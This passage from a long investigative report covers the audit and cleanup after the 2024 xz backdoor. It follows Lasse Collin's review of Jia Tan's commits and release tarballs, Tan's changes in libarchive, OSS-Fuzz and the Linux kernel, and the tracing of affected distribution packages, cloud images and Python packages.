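Five of the nine commits added or replaced binary test files, which a reviewer can't read as source code. Collin responded by reducing the number of such files that people have to take on trust. He said that RISC-V test files could return only along with a program that generates them. He added such a program, with instructions, for ARM64. He dropped some very old tests for two other processor types, partly because nobody could easily reproduce the file they used. He also made the CMake build work without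 the test directory, so cautious packagers can simply delete the directory to ensure that nothing in it affects the result.

Most of Tan's code was still in the project, and his name stayed in its list of authors under the heading "Special author", with a note about the backdoor.

### One dot in a build file

Landlock is a Linux kernel feature that lets a program restrict itself. The Linux kernel documentation's *Landlock* (2026) explains that even a process without special privileges can give up rights, such as general access to files or the network, to limit the damage from a bug or malicious behaviour. This suits xz because people use xz to open files from strangers.

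Packagers can build XZ Utils with Autotools or CMake. Both check whether the system supports Landlock before they enable the sandbox. CMake checks by trying to compile a short program that uses Landlock. If the program does not compile, CMake treats Landlock as unavailable and builds xz without it.

The original test was too weak, because it only looked for a header file. Collin confirms in his notes that he and Tan had discussed the need for a fix. Tan's commit of 26 February, two days after the release of 5.6.0, made the test require the necessary system calls as well. But it also added a line containing only a full stop to the test program in CMakeLists.txt, the file that controls the CMake build. The full stop was between the list of header files and the first function, where it is not valid C, so every compiler rejected the program. CMake therefore never enabled the sandbox on any machine,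 although the build itself still succeeded.

Collin fixed this on the afternoon of 30 March with a patch in *CMake* that replaces the line containing the dot with an empty one (Collin, 2024). His whole explanation is "It never enabled it." The next day Loganaden Velvindron traced the dot to Tan with "git blame", which shows which commit last changed each line. He posted Tan's innocent-looking commit message in the thread under Freund's report.

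Collin had apparently copied the sabotaged commit into the 5.6 branch a month earlier without noticing the sabotage. The copy is one of a batch and has a timestamp of 28 February in his time zone. Only he or Tan could have made it, and Colomar's search found only four commits that Tan had put into the repository with that time zone, none of them from that day. Collin could have copied the commit without reviewing it, but the dot was visible, and he found it within a day once he had reason to look for sabotage.

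An honest programmer could also make such an error. In February 2026 Collin (2026) corrected a misspelled name in the project's original, experimental CMake support, which may have broken the build on some systems. Tan also mistyped a name in the ARM64 code, which switched something off, and Collin treats this as a slip. The dot is similar in form to both errors. The case for sabotage is that the dot disabled a protection and was added between two releases that contained Tan's backdoor.

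It's unclear what Tan wanted from the dot. The backdoor's trigger worked through Autotools, so the dot didn't help it. Without the sandbox, a flaw in the decompression code would have been more dangerous, but Collin found no planted flaw there. Tan's earlier work on sandboxes had been good. In December 2023 he had added one to xzdec, a smaller decompression program. After the discovery, Collin watched for similar tricks. He noted that he saw no suspicious misspellings in one commit that moved sandbox code, and that another "really is just space change, no dots."

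### Why ifunc support went

The backdoor depended on ifunc, which liblzma used at start-up to select the fastest checksum code for the processor. Collin removed ifunc support in the clean-up, although he could have defended the commits that added it, since he had written three of them himself and Tan had only merged them.

In the commit message, Collin says that security was "*NOT*" his reason for removing the feature. It brought little benefit and needed quite a lot of extra code. It could affect speed only if an application called the checksum functions directly, and it was irrelevant to normal compression.

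The record supports him. A compiler bug could make programs crash at start-up when a packager built liblzma with ifunc and certain profiling settings. Detecting ifunc also caused trouble with musl, an alternative to the standard C library. Ifunc did not work with AddressSanitizer, a tool that finds memory errors while a program runs, so the project had to turn ifunc off for those tests and could not test the code in the form that users received. Przymus and Durieux also count removing ifunc as a way to reduce complex maintenance.

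In *Maybe we should get rid of ifuncs*, Weinberg (2024) asked the developers of glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, to reconsider ifuncs altogether because of the attack.

Whatever the motive, the removal also shortened the audit, because Collin could decide what to do with the code without settling whether Hans Jansen was an accomplice. In his notes, Collin gives no final verdict on Jansen's patches, saying only that they later needed some genuine fixes and are no longer relevant.

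### Time zones and a shortened security policy

While Collin was working, others looked for patterns in Tan's commits. Colomar noticed that 676 of the 690 had timestamps eight hours ahead of UTC, the international reference time, while the other fourteen were two or three hours ahead. He suggested that these fourteen were made during visits to an intelligence agency and deserved special attention. Two timestamps in different zones were only an hour and a half apart, which he took as a sign that at least two people used the account.

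Joey Hess replied to Colomar the same day that Collin had committed many of the fourteen himself, and that they showed signs of being patches he had applied from email, so they would carry his time zone. Vegard Nossum said Collin had already hinted at "normal boring maintainer edits" and asked people to wait for his account. The list's moderator, in a warning Colomar later quoted, said anyone can fake a time zone. He thought it more useful to search other projects for similar code than to guess where Tan lived.

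Collin's notes give the ordinary explanations. He and Tan sometimes put a commit in the other's name by agreement, and Git has options that reset dates when someone rearranges commits. One of these copies the author's date, including its time zone, into the committer field. Collin had never used that option and didn't know whether Tan had. Evidence from Colomar indicates that Tan did. Collin wrote a correction to a comment at 23:21:26 on 5 March. On master, its commit time is two minutes later, but Tan's copy in 5.6.1 has 23:21:26 in both the author and committer fields. Colomar then called his reading of these dates "a red herring".

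Judging by their titles, none of the fourteen commits with odd time zones was among the nine harmful ones, so a reviewer who began with them would have looked at the wrong commits first. Colomar's other suggestion, to suspect everything since 12 February 2024, was much better. It would have covered all nine harmful commits except the two from January.

Tan's last suspicious-looking commit shortened SECURITY.md, the file that tells people how to report a vulnerability. The longer text, which stayed in the 5.6 branch for a while, asked for the affected versions, an estimate of severity, steps to reproduce the problem and all relevant files. After the disclosure, it was easy to see the change as an attempt to make reports less useful. Collin explains that he had already asked Tan to simplify the forms for bug reports and proposed changes, and that shortening this file too seemed reasonable because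 people who report vulnerabilities don't need detailed guidance.

The policy asked reporters to keep a vulnerability private for 90 days, which looks different in hindsight. Collin had preferred 21 to 30 days, but Tan wanted to keep 90. Long private periods are common among honest projects, so Tan's preference proves little. Outsiders could check the explanation for the time zones against the repository, but they have only Collin's word for what Tan wanted.

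Another alarming-looking change had a purely technical explanation. In October 2023 Tan extended the use of an attribute that tells AddressSanitizer to ignore a function. Collin, who had introduced the attribute himself, calls it "obviously scary". The checksum code reads memory in aligned blocks of 16 bytes, so it may read up to 15 bytes before or after the data it needs and then discard them. AddressSanitizer reports this as an error, but the extra bytes are always in the same memory page as the data, so the read can't crash the program. Collin points out that this is easy to verify because the code reads memory in only a few places.

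### A bounds check that looked too small

Two of the commits that Colomar singled out changed the core of the decompression code in February 2024. The larger one added 532 lines and removed 224, far more than most of Tan's commits. Collin had asked for the change, and Tan had written the first versions in April 2023. Collin committed them in Tan's name, which explains their time zone. The commits' origin does not show that they are safe, and a decompressor is a good place to plant a flaw because it processes files from strangers.

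The LZMA method records data as a series of yes-or-no decisions and packs them using range coding. While unpacking, the decoder keeps a number called the range, which shrinks with each decision. When the range gets too small, a step called rc_normalize enlarges it and reads another byte of input. The decoder must check that this byte exists so that it doesn't read memory beyond the end of the input.

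The new code saves time by checking the available input only once in each pass through its main loop. The version that Collin committed checks for at least 21 bytes, but a single pass can run rc_normalize up to 48 times: 22 for decisions to which the decoder assigns a probability and 26 for bits stored directly. If each run read a byte, the decoder could read 27 bytes past the end of the input.

Collin answers that rc_normalize can't need a new byte every time, and writes that both mathematics and experiments have verified this. He doesn't set out the calculation, but the constants of the LZMA format allow a rough one. A directly stored bit halves the range and so uses one bit of input. A decision with a probability uses more if the unlikely outcome occurs. The format never lets that probability fall below 31 in 2,048, so the most that one decision can use is log₂(2048/31), or about 6.05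 bits. The worst possible pass therefore uses about

22 × 6.05 + 26 ≈ 159 bits,

which is just under 20 bytes.

Tan's commit required 20 bytes of input for the fast code. That was one byte too few in a rare case, because the fast code also ran rc_normalize one last time after the marker that ends the data. Collin raised the limit to 21. In his next commit he moved that final step to the slower code, which checks its input more often, and lowered the limit to 20 again. An attacker might plant such an error, but honest programmers often make it too. Collin lists the correction among his small edits and doesn't speculate about the motive.

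The design also has a history that does not depend on what either man said in 2024. The idea comes from Igor Pavlov's LZMA SDK, the original implementation. XZ Embedded, a smaller decoder from the XZ project, has made a comparable 20-byte check since 2009, and the Linux kernel has included that decoder since 2010, more than ten years before Tan's first patch. However, the old and new code look quite different, so a sceptical reviewer would have to follow the logic of both rather than simply compare the files.

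## How were the release files checked against the source?

Reading the commits could not show that the releases were safe, because the backdoor's trigger had existed only in tarballs. So Collin also compared the repository with the five earlier tarballs that Tan had made and signed (5.2.12 and 5.4.3 to 5.4.6). He found nothing malicious and published the results in his review notes on the Tukaani website.

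### Files that only the release contains

Attackers had put backdoors in release files before the xz attack. According to *Not In My Git Yard* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors, attackers broke into the distribution servers of two file-transfer programs, vsFTPd and ProFTPD, in 2010 and 2011. For several days, users downloaded releases with a backdoor that was not in the projects' repositories.

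The trigger was easy to hide because even a clean XZ tarball contains extra build scripts. The main one, configure, examines a computer before the software is compiled on it. Maintainers include it so that users don't need Autotools, the GNU tools that generate it. The Debian developer Otto Kekäläinen (2025) lists the extra files in a later, clean release, 5.8.1, in *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected*. The configure script alone has 26,434 lines, and the genuine version of build-to-host.m4, the file that Tan had altered, has 274.

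In February 2024 Tan added build-to-host.m4 to .gitignore, a list of files that Git should leave out of the repository. Lins and colleagues describe this as preparation for the attack. Collin considers the entry correct, because Autotools puts that file and several similar ones into every developer's working copy. Both may be right, since a correct entry also made the file's absence from the repository look normal.

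### How Collin compared the tarballs

| Part of the release | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| List of files | Checked for irregularities, such as a file that appears twice | Nothing wrong |
| Versions in different compression formats | Compared the uncompressed archives | Identical within each release |
| Files that are also in the repository | Compared with the repository | Identical, except for translations and one generated file, the ChangeLog |
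| Translation texts (.po) | Updated the repository's copies with the project's own command | Only the creation date differed |
| Compiled translations (.gmo) | Generated again from the texts | Identical |
| PDF documentation | Checked appearance and size | Normal, but not reproducible |

The check for repeated names is useful because a tar archive can hold two files with the same name. Unpacking the archive normally replaces the earlier copy with the later one, so a reviewer who looked only at the first could approve a file that nobody would use.

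The translations needed more work. When a maintainer makes a tarball, the build tools update each language's text file to match the current source code and then compile it into a binary file. Collin repeated both steps for 5.2.12, 5.4.6 and 5.6.1. The resulting binary files matched the released ones, which rules out hidden data that isn't in the readable text. But anyone repeating the test on 5.2.12 or 5.4.6 with version 0.22 or later of the translation tools has to add the "--no-redundancy" option. Without it, the files have harmless differences that an outside auditor could easily mistake for tampering.

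Collin could not reproduce the PDFs because each records when it was created and depends on the versions of the tools that made it. He relied instead on their normal appearance and on their sizes, which differed by only a few bytes. That makes a large hidden payload unlikely but does not rule out a small one. But a PDF could not have affected the build by itself, because another file would have had to extract the payload and run it.

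More importantly, Collin's notes explain how he checked the files that are also in the repository, the translations and the PDFs, but not how he checked generated build scripts such as configure, the kind of script that had contained the trigger. His verdict that the five tarballs are clean covers these scripts too, but 5.4.5 is the only release for which he describes comparing the whole tarball with one he had built himself.

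### The tag and change log of 5.4.4

The release tools generate a tarball's ChangeLog, a list of commits, from the Git history. In 5.4.4, the two newest entries have identifiers that match neither the 5.4 branch nor the release tag.

Tan had made the last two commits in one copy of the repository and applied them as patches to the branch he published on GitHub, which gave them new identifiers. He then published the tag from the first copy, so it pointed to a commit that was in no public branch, although its files were the same as those at the end of the 5.4 branch.

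One remedy was to overwrite the end of the public branch with the tagged commits, which would also have made the ChangeLog correct. But Collin thought someone might already have downloaded the branch, in which case a force push would have looked bad. They instead deleted the tag and recreated it on the commit already in the branch. Probably nobody had the old tag, because an ordinary "git fetch" doesn't download a tag whose commit isn't on any branch, and even Collin didn't have it. Collin didn't think it worth making Tan rebuild the tarballs, so the ChangeLog kept its two wrong identifiers.

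The new tag has a later signature date than the tarballs, so someone who didn't know the history would think Tan had changed the tagged source after the release. Outsiders have only Collin's account of the reason for the later date, but they can check themselves that the tagged files match the tarball.

The .zst tarball for 5.4.4 also has a late signature. Tan had compressed it at the default level, and after Collin noticed that it was much too big, Tan replaced it before announcing the release. The replacement unpacks to the same archive as the other formats, so its date is no cause for concern.

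### The wrong file owners in 5.4.5

A tar archive records an owner, a group and access permissions for each file. The standard Autotools command, "make dist", copies these from the computer it runs on. Collin dislikes that, so XZ Utils has its own command, "make mydist", which sets the owner and group numbers to zero and makes the permissions uniform. In Tan's archives of 5.4.5, the owner and group numbers were not zero and the permissions varied.

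Collin noticed the problem before the release became official. The simplest explanation was that Tan had used "make dist" by mistake. Tan would not admit to this, though Collin remarks that doing so would have been the easiest way to stop his questions. Collin built the tarball himself, compared all its files with Tan's, found nothing else wrong and let the release go ahead.

The same comparison would probably have exposed the backdoor's trigger. A 5.6.0 tarball built on Collin's computer would have contained either the genuine build-to-host.m4 or no such file, so Tan's version would have shown up as a difference. Collin does not say in his notes whether he compared 5.6.0 this way before its release.

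### What an unexplained oddity is worth

Harmless mismatches are common. *On the Variability of Source Code in Maven Package Rebuilds* (2026) reports that 23 of 28 packages from Maven, a distribution system for Java software, were distributed with at least one source file that was missing from the project's repository.

Three days after the xz disclosure, Engelhardt (2024), in *From xz to ibus*, reported that a tarball of ibus, a program for typing in many languages, differed from its repository. After he set aside the generated build files, some differences remained that he called "benign, but unexplicable", including an older copyright date. In *Re: From xz to ibus* (2024), a participant who signed as Simon traced most of them within hours to scripts that generate the files, but could only guess why one translation differed. The ibus developer Takao Fujiwara (2024) answered, "I don't understand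 what are your issues", and recommended his own uploaded archives over the ones GitHub generates. Fujiwara's reply explained no more than Tan had, but nobody in the exchange reported anything malicious.

To look for similar backdoors on a larger scale, Hank Leininger and James examined about 50,000 build files of the type Tan had altered, taken from the packages of several distributions (Leininger, 2024, *Update on the distro-backdoor-scanner effort*). About 5,000 matched no known original, which was too many to read. These files carry a serial number, and Tan had raised his from 3 to 30, so Leininger and James also searched for large jumps in that number. They found the xz trigger and two other jumps that seemed benign.

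A mismatch alone is therefore very weak evidence of an attack. A jump in the serial number looks like much stronger evidence, since one in three files with such a jump was malicious. But they searched for it only because they already knew Tan had used it, and the next attacker could leave the number unchanged.

By this standard, the wrong file owners in 5.4.5 are almost no evidence of tampering, because using the wrong command is an easy mistake. Tan's refusal to explain is somewhat better evidence, since an honest maintainer had little to lose by admitting the mistake, but people also evade questions out of pride. Collin's comparison showed that 5.4.5 was safe whatever the explanation, but not whether he should trust the next tarball. Tan's refusal was a reason to build that one himself too.

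### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with a particular private key signed exactly this file. Kekäläinen notes that it doesn't prove whose key it is, so users must check that separately, for example against the fingerprint on the project's website. It also doesn't prove that the file matches the repository or is safe to run. In an interview on the podcast Open Source Security, he pointed out that all the signatures on the backdoored releases were valid because the attack came from inside the project. Signatures can protect users from a stranger who replaces a file on a server, but they didn't protect users from Tan, who was entitled to sign the releases.

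The signatures still helped to limit the audit. Liguori warned against the older tarballs on the assumption that the attacker held the signing key for all of them. Björn Persson raised a similar worry on a Fedora mailing list. Fedora had adopted Tan's public key in May 2023 with version 5.4.3, and the same key had apparently signed files on both GitHub and tukaani.org. Persson concluded that the attacker either could upload to tukaani.org as well or had stolen an honest developer's key and accounts.

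Collin answered both within a day with his account of the separate keys and servers. His first statement was online by 15:32 UTC on 30 March, 23 hours after Liguori's message, and Solar Designer (2024) copied it to the mailing list in the thread under Freund's post. If the account is right, Collin must have put Tan's signed files on tukaani.org himself, which Persson had not considered. If Collin and Tan had shared one key, nobody could have used the signatures to tell which releases needed this extra check.

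People who did not yet trust Collin could use Gentoo's stored checksums to rule out later tampering, and James had seen no sign of any. Checksums could not help if a file had been bad from the start, so Gentoo temporarily blocked every version from 5.4.3 onwards. Gentoo's *xz-utils* page said this was because a "potentially compromised upstream maintainer" had signed them, but that there was no evidence of malicious code.

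### Could Debian have noticed the difference?

Kekäläinen wanted to know whether a careful Debian packager could have caught the backdoor when importing 5.6.0. He downloaded Debian's xz packages from 5.2.4 onwards and showed how to verify their signatures and compare their checksums with the original project's files. He then used git-buildpackage, as many Debian packagers do. It can add a tarball's contents as a separate commit on top of the project's own Git history, so a packager can see every difference between the two.

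The altered script would have been visible there, but Kekäläinen doubts that anyone would have recognised it as malicious. A new Autotools file in a release is normal. These files mix two programming languages and routinely build commands out of text and run them, so Tan's additions did not look unusual. The only clue he found was the serial number 30, where other packages in Debian had 3, 5a or 5b. The commit with the two test files had no explanation and no new test code, but careless commits often look like that. He thinks only another XZ developer could have seen that it was unusual for the project.

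His conclusion is "Not detectable with reasonable effort". He thinks the backdoor would probably have stayed hidden for months or years if it had not slowed SSH logins. In the interview, he said that a new release can contain tens of thousands of changed lines, more than a volunteer can review every two months. He had also asked a language model to look for malicious changes in a comparison of packages, and it found none, but he did not say which model or versions he used.

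This is convincing for a packager who compares the tarball with the repository, because the whole script then appears as new. It is less convincing for one who compares the script with the genuine GNU version. *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) prints that comparison, and Tan's version adds only 27 lines and changes one. Kekäläinen considered making such comparisons but thought that checking every such file against other packages would take "an insane amount" of extra work. James and Leininger automated the search but were still left with thousands of unmatched files.

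Malka, a developer of the NixOS distribution, proposes compiling the program twice, once from the tarball and once from the repository, and comparing the results. This ignores harmless differences in documentation and build files, but it works only if compiling the same source always produces an identical program, as it does for XZ Utils. When he tried it on the backdoored version, the two libraries were identical because the backdoor stayed inactive on NixOS. They differed, at 210 and 258 kilobytes, once he set a variable that made the build look like one for an RPM package. Debian's builds met the backdoor's conditions, so the test should have detected the backdoor there, but an attacker who expected the test could choose conditions that it did not meet.

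In his reply about ibus, Simon wanted projects to make their tarballs reproducible, so that anyone could generate an identical copy from the repository with a few commands. According to Malka, the database project PostgreSQL already does this. XZ Utils came close with its clean releases of May 2024. James rebuilt them almost exactly and encouraged others to repeat the test with "make mydist". Collin also stopped including prebuilt web pages of programming documentation in the tarballs, partly to reduce the number of generated files.

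## What was done about his work in other projects?

Collin's review and tarball checks covered only XZ Utils, but Tan had also contributed to other projects. On Fedora's developer list, the packager Richard Jones recalled that Tan had been "very insistent" that Fedora should update to 5.6.0. Adams replied by asking what else in Fedora Tan had worked on, and argued that people should suspect "anything they might have touched". Adams thought that either someone had taken over Tan's computers or Tan had acted on purpose, and suspecting all of Tan's work made sense in both cases.

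The rule helped people find code to review, but not decide what to do with it. Nobody is known to have found a second backdoor in Tan's work on other projects. Two of his changes had weakened a check, and the rest was suspect only because he had been involved.

| Project | Tan's part | Effect on safety | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| libarchive | Removed a filter from error messages | Weakened a protection | Fix written about six hours after the disclosure, then a wider review |
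| OSS-Fuzz | Had one feature of xz switched off during tests | Weakened a test, for a valid technical reason | Irrelevant once Collin removed the feature |
| Linux kernel | Reviewer, co-developer and proposed maintainer | None found | Patches withdrawn after 11 hours, accepted five months later |
| XZ Embedded and XZ for Java | Work on sister projects of XZ Utils | None found | Cleared by Collin |

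### The filter in libarchive

Libarchive, a library for reading and writing archive files, includes a command-line tool called bsdtar. When bsdtar fails to unpack a file, it prints an error message, which can include text from the archive. In a malicious archive, that text can contain control characters, which a terminal treats as commands. Libarchive therefore had its own printing function, safe_fprintf, to filter them out. On 30 March, Ormandy told the mailing list that Tan had replaced calls to safe_fprintf with the ordinary fprintf, which has no filter. He thought the change pretty minor, but "a bit suspicious" now that people knew Tan had been hiding a backdoor.

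By then, the FreeBSD developer Ed Maste had repaired it with a fix that added three lines and removed two. The code he repaired still filtered the file's name but not the error text after it, so an attacker would have had to get control characters into that text.

Tan's change to libarchive had spread further than the backdoor. Debian's stable edition contained the change, although no stable version was known to contain the backdoored xz. Debian's copy of the fix (Maste, 2024, in *robust-error-reporting.patch*) dates from 30 March. FreeBSD (Maste, 2024, in *tar*) and Gentoo applied the fix on 31 March, and Slackware released a corrected package in April.

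People described the same small fix, and the problem it addressed, very differently. Maste titled the fix "make error reporting more robust and use correct errno", which does not mention an attack. A GNU distribution named the patch file *gnu packages patches libarchive remove potential backdoor.patch*. Slackware's *libarchive (SSA:2024-099-01)* (2024) calls the problem a "possible vulnerability" introduced by Tan. In a Gentoo bug report (2024), one commenter insisted that Tan's change was "VERIFIED MALICIOUS", saying test cases showed that unpacking a crafted archive with bsdtar could let an attacker run code.

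If the test cases worked, they showed that the weakness was usable, but not that Tan had meant it to be used. The commenter also conceded that the same attack might be possible without Tan's change. Solar Designer considered the weakness unusable for large-scale attacks, since most command-line tools print file names unfiltered, and James agreed. Solar Designer guessed that Tan had been testing whether a project would accept a change that made it less secure. This fits what Tan did later, but it is only a guess.

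Restoring the filter took almost no work, so libarchive's maintainers did it without having to determine Tan's intent. They also opened a public issue to coordinate a review of his other contributions, and one of them opened a second issue to discuss a better fix.

### The feature switched off in Google's tests

OSS-Fuzz feeds large amounts of malformed input to a program and watches for crashes and memory errors. In July 2023, about two weeks after Hans Jansen sent his ifunc patches, Tan had OSS-Fuzz build xz without ifunc, which he said was incompatible with AddressSanitizer, the memory checker used in the tests. In *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, Cox writes that this change may have been innocuous on its own but also prepared for using ifunc later.

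Tan's reason for disabling ifunc was true, as Collin's notes confirm, so the reviewers at OSS-Fuzz would have had no grounds to refuse the change even if they had checked it. The change also did not hide the known backdoor, because an OSS-Fuzz build did not meet the conditions for activating it, with or without ifunc. Its actual effect was to leave the ifunc code untested.

Tan's position as the project's main contact at OSS-Fuzz was probably more useful to an attacker than the ifunc setting. In March 2023, Collin approved the change that made Tan the main contact, and from then on OSS-Fuzz sent Tan reports of newly found errors. If Tan had planted a memory error in the decoder, he would have been among the first to hear that the tests had found it.

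Nobody had to reverse the ifunc setting, because Collin's removal of ifunc from XZ Utils left it with nothing to switch off.

### The kernel patches that named him

On 20 March 2024, Collin, in *[PATCH 00/11] xz*, proposed eleven patches to update the Linux kernel's copy of XZ Embedded, the project's smaller decoder. They changed the licence text, revised the documentation and added filters that improve compression of programs for ARM64 and RISC-V processors. Collin (2024), in *[PATCH 01/11] MAINTAINERS*, proposed himself and Tan as maintainers, explaining that he had forgotten to list himself since 2010 and that "Nowadays Jia Tan is the other maintainer." The patch listed Tan as its reviewer.

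Ivan Delalande pointed out the patches on the security mailing list three hours after Freund's post and copied Andrew Morton, the kernel developer handling them. Within another hour, the kernel security developer Kees Cook had asked Morton to accept no code from Tan, Collin or anyone else associated with tukaani.org. Corbet noticed that the patches had already spent a few days in linux-next, where kernel developers test changes meant for a later release. Morton removed them at 02:56 UTC on 30 March, eleven hours after the disclosure and before they reached the main kernel.

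Nobody had found a fault in the patches at that point, but Cook wanted them held back until people understood the backdoor. He also suggested reviewing past contributions, and the journalist Jonathan Bennett asked for a re-examination of all of Tan's and Collin's earlier work. Holding the patches back caused little disruption because no released kernel depended on them, and Collin replied later that day that none were urgent. In a message archived by Openwall, Vegard Nossum said he thought the series was safe and was meant to make people upgrade xz faster, but that it still deserved more scrutiny.

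The closer reading found a problem in the last patch, which made the kernel's build script run xz to check the installed version and execute the output as shell commands. A compromised xz could have output commands that tampered with the kernel during the build. A reader posting as angel.lkml proposed accepting only lines that had the expected variable names and a number.

The same reader admitted that a compromised xz could do similar damage without this line, by altering the source files directly or by unpacking a modified kernel. The line would only have reduced the code needed for the attack. Anyone who considered it sabotage would also have had to suspect Collin, who had sent the patch. Programmers often write such shortcuts when they trust the program they are calling, and the stricter version was worth having whatever the motive for the original line.

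On 21 July, Collin (2024), in *[PATCH v2 00/16] xz*, submitted a revised series of sixteen patches. The version committed by Collin (2024) lists James as reviewer in place of Tan. The kernel log for Collin (2024) dates the new RISC-V filter to 1 September, and Phoronix, in *Updated XZ Code For The Kernel Looks Like It's Ready For Linux*, expected the series in Linux 6.12. The filters that Morton removed in March thus went in about five months later, after a second person had reviewed them.

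Collin left Tan out of the commit messages and the list of maintainers. Nossum had noted that the March version credited Tan as co-developer of the filters. Leaving his name out was understandable, but someone who later searches the kernel's history for Tan will not find this work. In XZ Utils, Collin had kept Tan in the list of authors with a note about the backdoor, which is more useful to an auditor.

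Suspicion also affected software that only used the new filters. Squashfs-tools, which creates compressed file systems, had added support for the ARM64 filter but reverted it "due to backdoor fears", as Collin put it in July, when he was still trying to get it restored.

### XZ Embedded and XZ for Java

The only public result for the two sister projects is one sentence in Larhzu's statement on the backdoor, where he writes that both repositories "are fine and never had malicious or suspicious content". Unlike for XZ Utils, he does not list the commits he examined or explain how he checked them.

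The verdict on XZ Embedded has some independent support, because its code also went through review for the kernel. Readers have to rely more on Collin's word for the Java version, because he overwrote its history on GitHub and two of Tan's commits were lost.

### Who else had been involved?

Several other accounts had helped Tan, whether or not the people using them knew it. Cox found that Jansen's request that Debian adopt 5.6.1 had drawn support from addresses, besides those of Kumar, Ens and Jansen, with no trace elsewhere on the internet. On the day of the disclosure, a participant in the discussion started by Corbet wondered what other packages "this 'Hans'" had asked Debian developers to upload for him.

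Cox reports that Jansen does not otherwise exist on the internet. This makes it more likely that the identity was invented, but it is weak evidence that the attacker did nothing else, because someone who uses a new name for each task leaves only a short history under each one.

Some later reports state this suspicion as fact. A student paper, *liblzma foss and free backdoors*, lists Kumar, Jansen, krygorin4545 and misoeater91 as "confirmed aliases" of the attacker, but nobody has publicly confirmed who was behind any of them. Honest users also complain about slow maintainers and ask distributions for new versions, so the better evidence against these accounts is the combination of their timing, narrow interests and lack of any other online presence. Even that would fit some real people who had opened a new email address to report a problem.

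Suspicion also spread on much weaker grounds. One person in the discussion under Corbet's post claimed, without giving evidence, that the same author had signed libarchive's releases. If people had believed this, every release with that signature would have needed the kind of check that Collin gave Tan's tarballs. Another saw "a clue" in people trying to add support for LoongArch, a Chinese processor design, to various projects. This would have cast suspicion on a whole group of developers because of the hardware they worked on. People even asked James why Tan followed him on GitHub, although both had been involved in the XZ project's small community, whose chat channel had only about ten members before the disclosure.

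Collin was the clearest case of an innocent person affected by the response. GitHub had suspended his account, and Cook's request had treated him the same way as Tan. Less than a day after that request, Cook wrote to him, "I'm sorry this has happened to you." The kernel developers were able to stop using Collin's patches without deciding whether he was guilty. Nothing they did was hard to undo, whereas a public accusation would have been harder to take back.

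### What a search by name can find

People found Tan's outside work through public records. GitHub lists proposed changes under the account that made them, so Tan's requests to libarchive and OSS-Fuzz could be traced to him. The kernel patches were in a mailing list archive, with Tan's name and address in the text. These records made the search fast, and volunteers had pointed out both the kernel series and the libarchive change within about a day.

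The search of other projects only worked because Tan had used the same identity everywhere. If he had sent the libarchive change under an unrelated name, it would probably still be there, since it looked minor and caused no known trouble. Jansen's patches were easier to notice because they were in XZ Utils itself, where people were already reading everything connected with ifunc. They would have had no reason to look at a helper who had worked only on another project and never mentioned xz.

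Searching for an attack technique instead of a contributor's name avoids this problem. Leininger and James's scan of build files could have found a copy of the xz trigger no matter who wrote it, but it could not have found the libarchive change, because that used a different technique.

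## Where had the backdoored releases gone, and how were they traced?

Investigators had to look for copies of xz versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 on servers, in disk images and inside other software, because a search for Tan's contributions could not show which computers had received them. They also had to check whether any machine that had run either version had then produced compromised software. Build machines mattered most because they turn source code into the packages that users install, so an intruder there could alter programs unrelated to xz.

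Copies of the backdoored releases were easy to find wherever someone had kept a list of packages and versions. Those lists couldn't show what a build machine with a copy installed might have done, and projects varied widely in how much they did to find out.

### Looking up the package

A distribution's package manager records the exact version of everything it installs, so an administrator could check a computer for the backdoored release with one command. The distribution also keeps a dated history of the versions it has published, so the administrator could work out within minutes how long the computer might have had that release.

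Bonaccorso could therefore list Debian's affected versions on the day of the disclosure, along with the upload date of the earliest. The security company AhnLab's *XZ Utils Library Security Update Advisory (CVE-2024-3094)* gives dates for openSUSE and for Kali, a distribution for security testers. openSUSE's dates end a day before the disclosure, probably because of an early warning. In *What we need to take away from the XZ Backdoor*, Mueller (2024) says SUSE's security team had a hint a few days ahead. He got involved early because he had packaged the new version for openSUSE.

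| System | Affected versions or dates in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Debian testing, unstable and experimental | 5.5.1alpha-0.1, uploaded on 1 February, to 5.6.1-1 |
| openSUSE Tumbleweed and MicroOS | 7 to 28 March |
| Kali Linux | 26 to 29 March |
| Fedora | Rawhide, the development version, and Fedora 41; accounts of Fedora 40 differ |
| Ubuntu 24.04, then in development | Only the staging area for new packages |
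| Homebrew | A backdoored version, since replaced |
| Debian stable and Red Hat Enterprise Linux | None known |

AhnLab leaves Fedora 40 off its list of affected products but still advises Fedora 40 users to downgrade. TechRadar's *Latest Ubuntu beta and other Linux distros delayed by xz-utils security issues* counts Fedora 40 as affected, along with Ubuntu 24.04 and some Arch Linux installation media. Ubuntu, however, says the library never reached the daily images of 24.04 and that only people who had installed it by hand were exposed.

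Version numbers could also be misleading. Homebrew, a package manager used mostly on Macs, had published a backdoored version, according to the Python forum's *CPython, PyPI, and many Python packages are not affected by the backdoor*. But Homebrew's copy should have been harmless, because the backdoor went only into Debian and RPM packages. Debian's emergency package could also be mistaken for a backdoored one, because it was labelled 5.6.1 but built from older code. Telling whether a copy was backdoored therefore required knowing how it was built or examining the compiled file. Within a day, the security company Binarly released a free tool, XZ.fail, which looks for suspicious ifunc code instead of a version number. Binarly claims that it produces almost no false alarms.

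### Cloud images and Python packages

When Debian replaces a package in its archive, the disk images it has already built still contain the old version. Cloud customers start virtual servers from such images, and Debian builds new ones daily for its development versions, unstable and testing. Each image has a manifest that lists the packages inside it. On 30 March, Vandegrift, in *Bug#1068107*, used the manifests to work out which images to withdraw. He named every unstable image since 27 February and every testing image from 5 to 28 March.

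These dates fit with 5.6.0 entering Debian unstable on 26 February, since packages normally wait there before moving to testing. But Vandegrift had read only the manifests for Microsoft's Azure cloud service and one type of processor, because they came first in the directory. He also noticed that the newest unstable images still listed 5.6.0, although Debian had replaced it by then, and said he had not looked into why.

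Vandegrift could identify the images but not remove them, because nobody had set up his account on the machines that stored them. Bastian Blank (2024) replied by pointing to an entry in Debian's task list for the incident.

Python's developers could quickly check Python itself because they keep copies of the outside source code they build into it. PyPI, the public index of Python packages, was harder to check because many of its packages contain compiled copies of libraries, and no central list recorded which versions. A search of the packages for files with liblzma's name found neither bad version, but the forum post reporting it warned that the method "isn't fool-proof". It would miss a copy that had been renamed or compiled into a larger file. The better reason for confidence was that most of these packages were built on stable distributions, which had never received the backdoor. PyPI's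 own servers also ran Debian's stable edition.

### What might a build machine have done?

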